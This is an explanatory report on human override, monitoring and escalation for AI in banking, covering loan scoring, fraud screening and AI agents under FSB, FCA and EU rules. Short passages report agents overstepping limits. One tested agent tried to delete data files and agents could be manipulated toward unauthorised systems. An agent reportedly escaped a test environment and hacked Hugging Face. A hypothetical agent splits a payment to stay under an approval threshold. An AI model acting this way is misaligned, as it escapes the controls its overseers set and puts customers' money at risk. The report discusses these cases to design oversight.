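# Human override, monitoring and incident response for AI in bank operations

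## How banks use AI in daily work and who runs it

Banks use several kinds of artificial intelligence (AI). They have used machine learning the longest. A machine learning program learns from past cases, such as loans that customers repaid or failed to repay, and estimates the outcome of a new one. Banks use it to score loan applications, flag card fraud and screen payments for signs of money laundering. Generative AI produces text, code, images or other content, usually with a large language model. Banks use it to draft credit papers and answer customers. An AI agent plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools or other software, with limited human direction.

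In the United Kingdom, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have surveyed AI adoption four times. The latest survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), received replies from 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other providers. Of these, 86% used AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The share was 75% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and 58% in 2022, but the regulators warn against direct comparison because the respondents and scope changed. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* gives a much lower figure for a different sample, with 21% of finance and real-estate firms using AI in early 2025. It adds that across the economy, larger firms adopt AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones.

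### One loan application

A hypothetical lender's software receives 10,000 personal loan applications a month. It approves 6,000, declines 3,000 and refers 1,000 to underwriters, the staff who assess credit by hand. All figures for this lender, here and later, are made up for illustration.

When an applicant asks to borrow £8,000, the software first collects the application form, a credit bureau's record of past borrowing, and perhaps a year of current-account transactions. If a data feed breaks at this stage, for example because the bureau changes the format of one field, every later step can still run normally on wrong numbers.

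The model turns the data into a score, in this case an estimated probability that the applicant will default within a year. If the score is 6% and the model is right, the lender should expect six defaults among every 100 applicants with that score. The lender then compares the score with a cut-off chosen by people. If a repaid loan earns the lender *m* and a default loses it *L*, lending at default probability *p* is profitable on average when (1 − *p*)*m* > *pL*, or *p* < *m*/(*m* + *L*). With £400 earned and £5,000 lost, the break-even point is 400/5,400, or about 7.4%. The lender might therefore approve automatically below 5%, decline automatically above 10%, and send the cases in between to a person, because a small error in the estimate could change the right decision.

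A referral is a case that the system sends to a person instead of deciding it automatically. The 6% applicant's case is a referral. The underwriter sees that the applicant's income fell for four months last year, asks why, learns that the applicant was on parental leave that has since ended, and approves the loan. If the system had declined the application and a member of staff had then approved it, that would have been an override, which is a person's decision to replace a model's output with a different one.

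The underwriter may not be reading raw documents, either. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes one case in its June consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). A medium-sized regional bank built an "AI Approver Assistant" that extracts figures from small businesses' financial documents and drafts the credit narrative. It cut the time needed to prepare a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. The tool extracted financial data with over 80% accuracy, so nearly one item in five could still be wrong, and the approver has to notice any errors in a file the tool prepared.

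Lenders commonly count a loan as in default once a payment is 90 days late, so with monthly instalments a bad approval takes at least four months to appear in the figures, and usually longer. A bad decline may never appear, because the applicant who would have repaid borrows elsewhere or goes without, and the lender has no repayment record to compare with the score. At the invented lender, 3,000 automatic decisions a month produce no outcome data apart from complaints.

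A large regional bank described in the FSB's draft uses AI models to watch small-business borrowers for signs of failing cash flow. In 2022, it identified over 95% of the loans that went bad, and did so at least three months before repayment problems began. Over 80% of the at-risk borrowers it identified avoided default. The case study does not report the number of false alarms or estimate how many of those borrowers would have recovered without help.

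### How other uses differ

A bank has time to consider a lending decision. Other uses of AI allow less time, or their errors are hard to spot for different reasons. The entries below are rough descriptions of typical cases, and individual banks will vary.

| Use | Time to act | Can the bank undo it? | When an error shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan scoring | Seconds, or days with a referral | A decline, yes; a paid-out loan, hardly | Months for a bad approval, perhaps never for a bad decline |
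| Fraud alerts | Under a second to a few minutes | A blocked payment, yes; stolen money, often not | Minutes for a wrongly blocked customer, days or weeks for missed fraud |
| Money-laundering screening | Hours to weeks, while staff investigate | Mostly, until the bank reports the customer or closes the account | Often never, because the bank seldom learns who was guilty |
| Customer chat | Seconds | Partly; the customer may already have acted on a wrong answer | When a customer complains or staff read a sample of chats |
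| AI agents | Seconds per step, over many steps | Depends on what the agent can reach | At once, or many steps later |

Because fraud detection has to be fast, people can approve its rules in advance and leave software to apply them to payments. One large international bank in the FSB's draft already monitored more than 80 million signals a day when it added an agent that looks for new scam patterns and proposes rules for catching them. The bank's fraud analysts approve every new rule before it goes live. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and in the first six months of financial year 2026 it helped the bank to reduce its losses from fraud by more than a fifth.

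Agents are harder to place in the table because so much depends on their permissions. An agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake at any of them, and the FSB's draft guidance warns that the resulting actions may be difficult or impossible to reverse. The final version came out in October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) highlights one of its case studies, in which a large life insurer found during testing that someone could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

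The FSB's June draft also suggested adapting staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the FSB dropped that idea from the final text and now asks firms to recognise that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

### From pilot to production

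In a pilot, a small group of staff tries a system for a limited time, often on selected cases, while the developers are on hand and the old process is still running. In production, the system handles real customers at full volume, and the old process tends to gradually fall out of use.

A small pilot can miss a fault that will regularly affect customers at full volume. If a lender's model mishandles one application in 1,000, a pilot of 200 applications has an 82% chance of containing no such case (0.999 to the power of 200). At 10,000 applications a month, the same fault would affect about ten people each month.

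The data a model processes in use can also differ from its training data. A large international bank described in the FSB's draft found this when testing a machine-learning model for its trading business. The model also failed to beat the existing one consistently, so the bank postponed it. Even a model that starts out well matched to its data can lose accuracy through drift, a change over time in its inputs or in the relation between inputs and outcomes. A supplier may also change the model underlying a product without adequate notice. Banks often start a system on minor work and extend it to critical operations as they grow comfortable with it, so the system they depend on can end up quite different from the one they tested.

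The FSB's draft divides an AI system's life into seven stages: inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, re-evaluation, and retirement. A bank learns very little about the last three from a pilot.

### The three lines of defence and the model inventory

Banks commonly divide responsibility for risk into "three lines of defence". The first line is the business that uses the system. It includes the system owner, the named person who answers for the system's day-to-day use and results. For a lending model, this might be the head of personal loans. Above the owner is an accountable executive, who answers to the board and the supervisor for that area. The second line is an independent risk function, which assesses the model separately and tracks AI risk across the bank. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other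 two. The FSB's draft calls it essential that testers and auditors stay separate from the development team, and it would have staff who did not design the system monitor it after launch.

Outside suppliers often build the AI systems that banks use. DIGIT reports that in the 2026 UK survey, third-party products made up 39% of AI systems but 53% of those that firms classed as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. The owner of such a system is accountable for a model whose inner workings the supplier may not disclose.

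A bank needs to know which AI systems it has before it can divide up responsibility for them. A model inventory lists these systems and records each one's purpose, permitted and prohibited uses, data, responsible people, dependencies on other systems and test findings. Some large banks keep the inventory in dedicated software, while some banks with less AI use spreadsheets. The FSB found banks also listing the tools that each AI agent can access, and a few more mature banks "certify" agents for use within fixed boundaries and record that status. The inventory leaves out "shadow AI", the AI tools that employees adopt without permission.

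The inventory also records each system's materiality, which broadly means how much damage the system could do if it went wrong. The bank uses this to decide how strictly to control the system. The FSB's draft uses "materiality" only for a system's importance to the bank's survival, critical operations and legal duties, and "risk" for the features that could cause harm. This distinction matters most for agents. An agent that files documents is unimportant to the bank, but it could still do serious harm if it can open customer records. A bank that ranked its systems by importance alone would give that agent almost no monitoring.

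### Forms of human oversight

The FSB's draft counts oversight as meaningful only when people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It describes six common forms, which a bank can combine:

- Human-in-the-loop: a person approves each AI decision before it takes effect. The draft suggests this where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim.
- AI-in-the-loop: AI helps people oversee other AI, for example by raising alerts to which they respond.
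- Human-on-the-loop: the system acts by itself and a person intervenes periodically or when alerted. A chatbot might answer routine questions and alert staff when it detects a frustrated customer.
- Human-in-command: people set the system's purpose, limits and degree of autonomy without reviewing single decisions. The draft intends this for highly autonomous systems such as agents.
- Kill switch: a mechanism that lets a person halt or restrict the system, by shutting it down or by handing work back to staff in stages.
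- Customer appeal, which the draft calls "contestability": a customer can challenge an outcome, such as a declined loan, and seek redress.

By the FSB's definition, the invented lender does not have a human in the loop, though its managers might well say it does because it employs underwriters. The underwriters decide 1,000 cases a month, and the other 9,000 decisions take effect before anyone looks at them. Applicants can appeal the 3,000 automatic declines, but only some do.

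### How much banks let AI decide

The best recent figures on AI autonomy cover agents and come from the 2026 UK survey of 196 firms. DIGIT reports that, of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions, 80% had deployed agents, and the same share used agents to support human decisions. Agents carried out actions within predefined rules at 46% of firms, needed human approval for certain actions at 22%, and had broad autonomy at 2% (about two firms). Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. While 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews.

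Global figures look lower. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, a law firm's summary of a global survey, reports that over half of firms are experimenting with agents and around 21% are past the pilot stage, most of them probably young technology-based companies. The UK number may be higher partly because it includes office-productivity and coding agents, the most common types in the UK. CCAF's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, a University of Cambridge study covering 628 institutions, suppliers and regulators, also describes an industry in mid-transition. The FCA's *The Mills Review* describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

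These surveys count firms, so they are a poor guide to the share of decisions that software makes. The invented lender has no agents and would not count towards the 2%, but its scoring model and two cut-offs decide 90% of its applications.

Having a person review every case would be expensive. If a careful review takes 20 minutes, the lender's 1,000 referrals take 333 hours a month, or a little over two full-time underwriters at 150 hours each. Reviewing all 10,000 applications would take about 22 underwriters, and most of the extra hours would be spent on cases far from the break-even point. Human review of every case is not feasible for 80 million fraud signals a day.

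Banks have to ration human attention, and there are four main views on how. The first is that people should approve the decisions that affect customers most. The second is that people should supervise the system as a whole and leave individual decisions to it. The third is that banks should rely on automatic limits and AI monitors, with people responding to the alerts. The fourth is that existing bank rules, which already match the strictness of control to the risk, can settle the matter case by case.

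## The case for human approval of consequential decisions

Supporters of human approval want a person to approve certain decisions before the bank acts on them. Their first concern is the harm a mistake can do. If a bank wrongly freezes a current account, the customer may miss a rent payment that day, and an apology a week later does little to help. Some mistakes are also hard to reverse, such as a transfer to a fraudster who has since emptied the receiving account.

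Supporters also argue that a human reviewer can gather context that a model lacks. A scoring model uses only the data it receives, whereas an underwriter can phone the applicant and ask why their income fell.

The moral argument for human approval is that someone refused a loan should be able to put their case to a person who can change the outcome and has to answer for it. This argument holds even if the person is no more accurate than the model. The practical arguments depend more on evidence, because requiring underwriters' approval prevents little harm if they catch few of the model's errors.

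### What the FSB changed between June and October

The FSB's June draft already listed human approval of agents' actions among many steps that some institutions take. A bank would define which actions an agent may never take and which need a person's approval at a checkpoint. The draft's examples of actions needing approval were high-risk actions and steps outside the scope that people first gave the agent. For agents that move money, especially customers' money, a separate entry suggested approval by one or two people for transactions above a certain value, a person between the agent and the payment system, and a record of every transaction.

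The final guidance of 15 October is firmer than the draft. Firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and should oversee higher-risk uses more intensively, The Express Tribune reports. The FSB attributed the change to feedback on the draft, financial firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks that agents bring. A trigger such as "any payment above £5,000" or "any change to a customer's bank details" is more useful than a general instruction to check risky actions because staff can write it down and test it. An instruction to check "anything unusual" still requires someone to decide what is unusual.

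The case for human approval is also stronger once a bank drops the idea of agents as "synthetic employees". A manager who asks a new employee to clear the refund backlog by Friday can assume that the employee will not do it by refunding everyone. An agent might, if its goal is an empty queue. People usually stop and ask when following an instruction would have an odd result, but a bank cannot count on an agent to do so. The bank has to decide in advance when the agent must ask, and enforce that limit in software the agent cannot change. Agents getting past their limits is a real concern. The Express Tribune lists, among the incidents worrying policymakers, an OpenAI agent that escaped a controlled test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

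None of this is binding on banks. DIGIT notes that the FSB's 12 practices are voluntary, and that smaller firms and lower-risk uses may need less. UK firms can also consult the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what the regulator expects of those developing and deploying agents in financial services. Customers' enforceable rights come from legislation, and the EU has gone furthest in granting them.

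### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if its purpose is to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or set their credit score. The category excludes fraud detection systems and models that score companies.

Article 14 of the Act requires the provider, the organisation that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Article 26 requires the deployer, in this case the bank using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both provider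 and deployer, so it has both sets of duties.

Neither article requires a person to approve each credit decision. The Act's rule that two people must confirm a result before anyone acts on it applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. A lender could let software decide most applications and still comply, provided that competent staff watched the system and could reverse its decisions. The Act therefore supports good oversight more than it supports human approval of every decision.

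The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for credit scoring and similar uses, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A lender should confirm which date is in force before planning for compliance.

The EU's older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to the approval view. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. A bank that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the customer obtain human intervention, express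 a view and contest the decision. For many loan applicants, Article 22 therefore provides for human intervention only after the decision.

A bank might try to avoid Article 22 by putting an employee at the end of an automated process. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar arrangement in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and the applicant wanted to know how the bureau had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the bureau would owe applicants no explanation because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score worked.

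The ruling concerned a bureau, but its reasoning could also apply to a lender's own referrals. If the invented lender operated in the EU, and its underwriters approved nearly everyone who scored 6% and declined nearly everyone who scored 9%, they would be drawing strongly on the score, and a court might well treat the score as the decision. European data protection authorities had already taken a similar position in their guidance on Article 22, which counted human involvement only if the person had the authority and competence to change the result.

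The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a newer right that does not depend on what "solely" means. They can request human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, even if an employee made the final decision. They can then obtain an explanation, express their view, and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

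The UK has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets firms make most significant decisions by software alone, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Firms must tell customers about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The hypothetical lender could therefore keep its 3,000 automatic declines a month, as long as every declined applicant could have a person review the decision.

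### Choosing which cases a person sees

A review point is a step in a workflow where a person can approve, change or reject an AI output before it takes effect. The bank first has to decide which cases will stop there. The invented lender might combine five triggers, each of which misses something:

| Trigger | The lender's setting (invented) | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Score band | Default probability between 5% and 10% | Cases where the model is badly wrong and the score falls outside the band |
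| Value | Any loan above £20,000 | Small errors repeated across many loans |
| Low confidence | Missing income data, or an applicant unlike those in the training data | Errors in data that looks complete and ordinary |
| Vulnerable customer | A note on file of bereavement, serious illness or money trouble | Customers who have told the bank nothing |
| Random sample | One in 100 of the remaining automatic decisions | Rare faults |

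The score band is the obvious trigger, but it relies on the model's own scores to identify doubtful cases. Suppose the credit bureau changes a field and the lender's software starts reading annual income as monthly income. An applicant who should score 12% now scores 2%, and the loan goes out without review. The value trigger would still catch the largest of these loans because it does not depend on the score. A random sample could catch some of the others, but it would be slow to detect rare faults. With about 90 sampled cases a month, a fault that affects one application in 1,000 has a 9% chance of appearing in the sample each month.

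Triggers can change over time. The FSB's draft suggests temporarily increasing human oversight when a system performs poorly, and defining the conditions for moving from one form of oversight to another. If defaults started rising, for example, the lender could widen its band to between 3% and 12% until it found the cause.

Approval triggers for an agent have to specify particular actions, because nobody could approve every step. A sensible place to stop the agent is just before a step that has an effect outside the bank or that staff cannot undo, such as making a payment, deleting a record or sending a customer a letter. Approving the agent's plan at the start is quicker, but the agent may depart from the plan. If payments above £5,000 need approval, an agent trying to finish a £12,000 refund might send three payments of £4,000, without intending to deceive. The limit should therefore apply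 to the total sent to one recipient over a day or a week.

### One referral, from queue to decision

The applicant who asked for £8,000 and scored 6% is referred to an underwriter because of the score band. What the underwriter sees first could affect the decision. If the screen opens with "6%, refer: unstable income", the underwriter may read the rest of the file looking for instability. The lender could instead show the application and the bank transactions first. These show monthly pay of £2,600, which fell to £900 for four months and has since returned to £2,600. The underwriter would write down a provisional view, "affordable if the drop was temporary", before seeing the score and the main reasons for it. This order takes longer, and its value depends on how strongly reviewers lean towards the model's answer.

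The underwriter also needs a way to check the facts. If another AI tool has extracted the income figures, each figure should link to the page it came from. Otherwise, the underwriter will be checking one model's output against another's. If the bank buys its scoring system, the FSB's draft would have the bank check beforehand whether the supplier designed the system for effective human oversight.

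The lender allows 20 minutes for the case. The reviewer spends most of that time on a call to the applicant, who explains the parental leave and uploads a recent payslip. The lender can maintain this allowance only if staffing keeps up with referrals. If referrals rose from 1,000 to 1,500 a month and the lender hired nobody, each case would get about 13 minutes, and reviewers would probably cut the phone call first.

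The underwriter then needs the authority to disagree with the model in either direction. If accepting the model's suggestion took one click but rejecting it required a form and a manager's signature, a busy underwriter would soon learn to accept. The lender can avoid this by asking for a short reason either way and letting underwriters decide alone up to a set amount. An underwriter whose bonus depends on the number of cases closed also has a reason not to make the call. The FSB's draft recommends performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions.

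This loan is too small to need a second approval. For a £40,000 loan, or a large payment prepared by an AI agent, the lender would want a second person to agree before it sends the money. The second approver should see the original documents and decide before reading the first approver's conclusion. Otherwise each may assume the other has checked the documents.

The underwriter approves the loan and records the reason as "income drop temporary, parental leave ended, payslip seen". The lender can use this note to explain the decision if anyone questions it later. Notes from many cases can also reveal a fault in the model. If underwriters approve 40 applicants in three months for the same reason, the model is probably treating parental leave as a sign of financial trouble. Since mothers take most of the long leave, that could also be unlawful discrimination. The lender should then correct the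 model, because applicants just above the 10% cut-off may have the same history and never reach an underwriter.

The lender can also use the records to check its reviewers. The FSB's draft recommends investigating people who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes, which it calls "rubber-stamping", and people who override so often that the agent may be at fault. A careful reviewer may still approve nearly everything if the recommendations are good. The lender can test for carelessness by adding a few cases with known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches.

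The lender must also decide what happens if nobody reviews a referred loan application in time. Approving it automatically would defeat the purpose of referring it. Declining it automatically would leave the decision to software alone because the lender was short of staff. The invented lender keeps the application pending and tells the applicant about the delay. After one working day the case moves to another underwriter, and after two it goes to the team's manager. Passing a problem to someone with more authority or expertise under a rule set in advance is called escalation. If an agent's request to make a payment goes unanswered, the request should expire and the money should stay in the account.

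### When the customer asks for a person afterwards

Appeals bring a person in after the decision. They suit declined loans fairly well, because the lender can reverse a decline and the customer may have lost only some time. They are little use to someone whose savings have already gone to a fraudster.

A customer needs to know the reasons for a decision to argue against it. The Court of Justice ruled on this in February 2025, in a case involving the Austrian arm of the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that an algorithm or a complex formula would not be enough. If the bureau claimed a trade secret, it had to show the disputed information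 to a court or regulator, which would weigh both sides' interests. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions, including credit decisions.

Someone other than the original underwriter should decide the appeal, and that person should have access to new evidence and the power to change the outcome. Running the same data through the same model would only produce the same score.

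Appeals cannot replace human approval, mainly because few people use them. Suppose 90 of the invented lender's 3,000 declined applicants appeal in a month and 30 succeed. There might be a serious problem with the declines, or the people who appealed might have had the best cases. The lender cannot tell which without reviewing a random sample of the other 2,910.

### Delay, and the cases worth waiting for

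The main practical objection to human approval is that it slows decisions down. An applicant who could have had an answer in seconds waits a day for an underwriter and may borrow elsewhere. Approval also costs money, because reviewing all 3,000 automatic declines would take nearly seven more full-time underwriters. In fraud detection, holding a payment for human review may be no better for an honest customer than refusing it.

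Supporters reply that triggers confine the delay to the cases that matter, and simple arithmetic supports them. The invented lender earns £400 on a repaid loan and loses £5,000 on a default, so approving every applicant with a predicted default risk of 6% earns an average of £76 each (0.94 × £400 − 0.06 × £5,000). Suppose that half of these applicants actually have a 3% risk and half have a 9% risk. The lender would earn an average of £238 on each safer applicant and lose an average of £86 on each riskier one. An underwriter who could tell them apart perfectly would approve only the safer half, raising average profit per application to £119, a gain of £43 for perhaps £10 of staff time.

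Review helps the lender when what the underwriter learns could change the decision. Among applicants who score 2%, the same effort would gain the lender nothing, because it would want to lend to all of them even if half had a 1% risk and half a 3% risk.

This calculation counts only the lender's money, not the harm to a creditworthy applicant who is wrongly refused and then pays a more expensive lender or goes without a car needed for work. Someone who favours human approval to prevent harm to customers should therefore want more review of declines than profit alone would justify. The invented lender's score band does not provide that extra review, since the lender refuses every applicant above 10% without human review unless another trigger applies.

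The lender can also loosen its triggers when they become inconvenient. If the queue gets too long, the lender can clear part of it overnight by raising the lower edge of the band from 5% to 6%, and each loan that skips review looks harmless by itself. The independent risk function should have to approve such a change, as it would a change to the model.

Even well-chosen triggers are of little use if the reviewer has poor judgement. Let *q* be the probability that the underwriter sorts a 6% applicant into the correct group. Before the cost of the review, the average profit per application in pounds is then 238*q*/2 − 86(1 − *q*)/2 = 162*q* − 43. After paying £10 for the review, the lender makes more than the £76 from automatic approval only if *q* is above about 80%.

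## The case for supervising the system instead of each decision

An £8,000 loan can justify the cost of a 20-minute review. Most decisions that banks leave to software are smaller and come much faster. For these, some regulators and many firms would have staff supervise the system itself by setting limits on what it may do, watching its results, and stepping in when a case or trend breaks a limit. In the FSB's terms, this combines human-on-the-loop with human-in-command.

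### The arithmetic of scale

Suppose a bank screens 2 million payments a day for fraud. If staff spent one minute on each, the work would take about 33,300 hours a day, or roughly 4,760 people working seven-hour days. A minute is long enough to read little more than the recipient's name and the amount. If instead software screens every payment and holds 0.1% of them for a person to check, staff can spend ten minutes on each of the 2,000 alerts in about 333 hours, or 48 people's working day. The bank then needs about 1% of the staff, and they spend ten times as long on each flagged payment.

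Apart from any cost advantage, supervising the system can reveal faults that are visible only in totals. Suppose the model holds payments to one country four times as often as other payments, and nearly all the held payments prove legitimate. An analyst clearing them one by one sees a series of reasonable precautions, and releasing them doesn't stop the model from holding more the next day. A colleague who compares the rates by country can spot the problem within a day and have the model corrected.

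### Officials' doubts about human-in-the-loop

Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that Bank of England and FSB executives questioned in May 2026 whether human-in-the-loop works as a way to govern AI. They considered human checks on individual generative AI outputs inadequate and wanted firms to assign responsibility for the whole process. An employee who approves an AI-drafted credit paper can answer for that paper, but did not choose the model, its instructions or the documents it reads, and probably cannot change them. If the employee's approval is the bank's only control, nobody answers for those choices.

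Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, went further in a speech in Sintra, Portugal, that June. She said existing frameworks did not contemplate autonomous agents, and that relying on a human in the loop for all their actions was "unlikely to be realistic", as quoted in FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. She was partly concerned about the pace of change. The length of software task that the latest models could complete doubled about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024, according to Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*. Longer tasks generally involve more steps, so approving every step takes more and more staff time. But her remark was about *all* agent actions, so a bank could accept it and still require approval for large payments.

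Firms had already raised the problem with the Bank of England, whose *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026) says that agentic AI "challenged" the human-in-the-loop concept. The headline of Jakubowski (2026), *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*, is stronger than that record. Several participants also said that their traditional model validation, which emphasises understanding how inputs lead to outputs, would not be sustainable as generative and agentic systems spread. If a bank cannot fully understand a model before launch, it has to rely more on monitoring the results afterwards. These firms would save money if supervisors accepted fewer checks, so their testimony deserves some caution. They also disagreed about whether the industry's current level of caution was right.

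Supervising a system may also be difficult. The law firm Freshfields (2026), commenting on the FCA's Mills Review, expects human oversight, auditability and redress to become much more complex as firms and customers delegate tasks to AI.

### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in firms' use of AI. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on its supervisory work, its discussions with industry and its AI Lab, which helps firms test AI. According to a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the examples cover governance and accountability, operational resilience, and the Consumer Duty, including the treatment of vulnerable customers. The Consumer Duty is an existing UK rule that requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA has long said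 that it will not write separate rules for AI.

While preparing the examples, the FCA discussed topics with firms that included oversight and how they monitor outcomes, FOW (2026) reported in June. In the published version, the FCA urges firms to focus on consumer outcomes and resilience, according to Prickett (2026) in *UK FCA publishes report on good and bad uses of AI*. This emphasis gives some support to supervising the whole system, because records of individual approvals can't show that a bank's customers are generally well served. The bank needs to know how many honest customers it blocked, how long they waited, and whether vulnerable customers waited longer. Even when the averages are good, individual customers can still be harmed, for example when the bank holds a rent payment for three days.

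The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). This is a particular danger for a bank that supervises an AI system by its results, because the supplier of the model often supplies the performance dashboard too. The bank should calculate at least some of the figures itself, from its own complaints and fraud records.

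David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, said that the FCA's findings shed little light on what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). Others expect the FCA to crack down on failings anyway, as Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports. Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with the examples and be ready to show how they meet expectations. A bank that supervises by exception should therefore be able to explain why it chose its limits. Those limits will differ between uses, as Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone says of controls generally in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*.

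The FCA turned to AI agents in November, and its main concern is those that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale, according to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026). Firms and their senior managers keep their regulatory obligations when they use agents (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026). Speed and scale also let a fault spread quickly. The invented bank handles about 83,000 payments an hour, so a fault affecting 1% of them would reach more than 800 payments in an hour.

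### How supervision by exception works

Before the system goes live, the bank writes down limits for acceptable performance. The system owner proposes them and the independent risk function agrees to them. If they set the limits after a bad week, the people running the system can usually find a reason to exclude that week.

On a normal day at the invented bank, 300 of the 2,000 alerts prove to be fraud. Customers later report another 100 frauds among payments that raised no alert. The bank might set these limits:

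| Measure | Normal | Warning: the owner investigates | Action: staff take back some decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per day | 2,000 | Below 1,500 or above 2,500 | Below 1,000 or above 4,000 |
| Share of alerts that prove to be fraud | 15% | Below 10% | Below 5% |
| Reported frauds that raised no alert, per day | 100 | Above 130 | Above 200 |
| Average wait for an honest customer's held payment | 30 minutes | Over 1 hour | Over 3 hours |

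Software can check the first and last of these every few minutes. The number of alerts has a lower limit because a sudden drop can be a sign of a fault. If alerts fell from 2,000 to 900 overnight, a broken data feed would be a more likely cause than a drop in crime.

The bank also chooses the fraud score at which a payment raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more fraud, but it delays more honest customers and requires more staff. If a lower threshold doubled alerts to 4,000, the bank would need about 95 people. Team size can easily end up determining the threshold. If it does, the bank should record this openly as a decision about how much fraud it will tolerate.

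Each week, a senior analyst checks the staff's work by re-examining a sample of closed alerts without seeing the original decisions. The analyst also needs to examine payments that the model did not flag in order to check the model.

The system owner meets the fraud team, the risk function and the complaints staff, perhaps weekly at first and monthly once the system is stable. They discuss broken limits, overrides, complaints, sample results and any changes the supplier has made. The group needs the authority to restrict the system. If it decides not to act on a warning, the minutes should record who decided and why.

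When a measure reaches the action level, people go back to approving cases one by one. They cannot do this for all 2 million payments, so the bank has to specify which ones they will review. It might choose first payments above £5,000 to a new recipient. If there are 3,000 of these a day and each takes five minutes, the bank needs another 36 people. It should choose them in advance and keep them trained, because managers will be tempted to waive a trigger they cannot staff. The bank also needs a rule for returning decisions to the software. It could require ten working days of normal results and an explanation of what went wrong, since the figures might recover by chance while the fault remains.

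### Errors that raise no alert

All this assumes that the serious errors are among the exceptions. The fraud model estimates the probability that a payment is fraudulent by comparing it with past payments, and raises an alert if the probability is above a threshold, say 2%. If a fraudulent payment scores 0.05%, the model is confident but wrong, and the payment goes through without an alert.

Suppose a fraudster phones a customer, pretends to be from the bank's security team, and persuades the customer to move £9,000 to a "safe account". The customer uses their own phone and password, and paid a builder a similar amount last spring. Nobody has reported the receiving account. Few past payments with these features were fraudulent, so the model gives this one a low fraud score and the money leaves within seconds. The 48 analysts would never see the payment, however good they are at their jobs.

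The bank would also be slow to see the problem in its figures. If the new scam produced 150 extra frauds a day, the number of alerts and the share that proved to be fraud could both stay normal. Only customers' reports would rise, days or weeks later. With money laundering, the bank might not get even those reports.

A chatbot can fail in the same way. If it wrongly tells a borrower that there is no charge for repaying a loan early, the answer may read as fluently as a correct one. An alert for frustrated customers will miss the error because the borrower is happy with the answer.

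Supporters of supervision reply that the bank should also review a random sample of cases that raised no alert. Because the sample is random, a payment can be selected even if the system gave it a confident but wrong score. The bank can also use the error rate in the sample to estimate the rate among all the payments it let through.

Reviewing a sample of 500 payments without an alert a day, at ten minutes each, would take the invented bank another 12 people. The reviewers would quickly notice a fault affecting one payment in 100. But on a normal day only about one in 20,000 of these payments is fraudulent, so the sample would include a fraudulent one about every 40 days. The bank can improve its chances of finding fraud by sampling more heavily where mistakes cost most, such as large payments to new recipients.

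The reviewer also needs information that the model lacked. An analyst who looks up the £9,000 payment will see the familiar phone and the ordinary amount, and will probably let it through as well. A call to the customer could uncover the scam, so the ten minutes have to include time for one.

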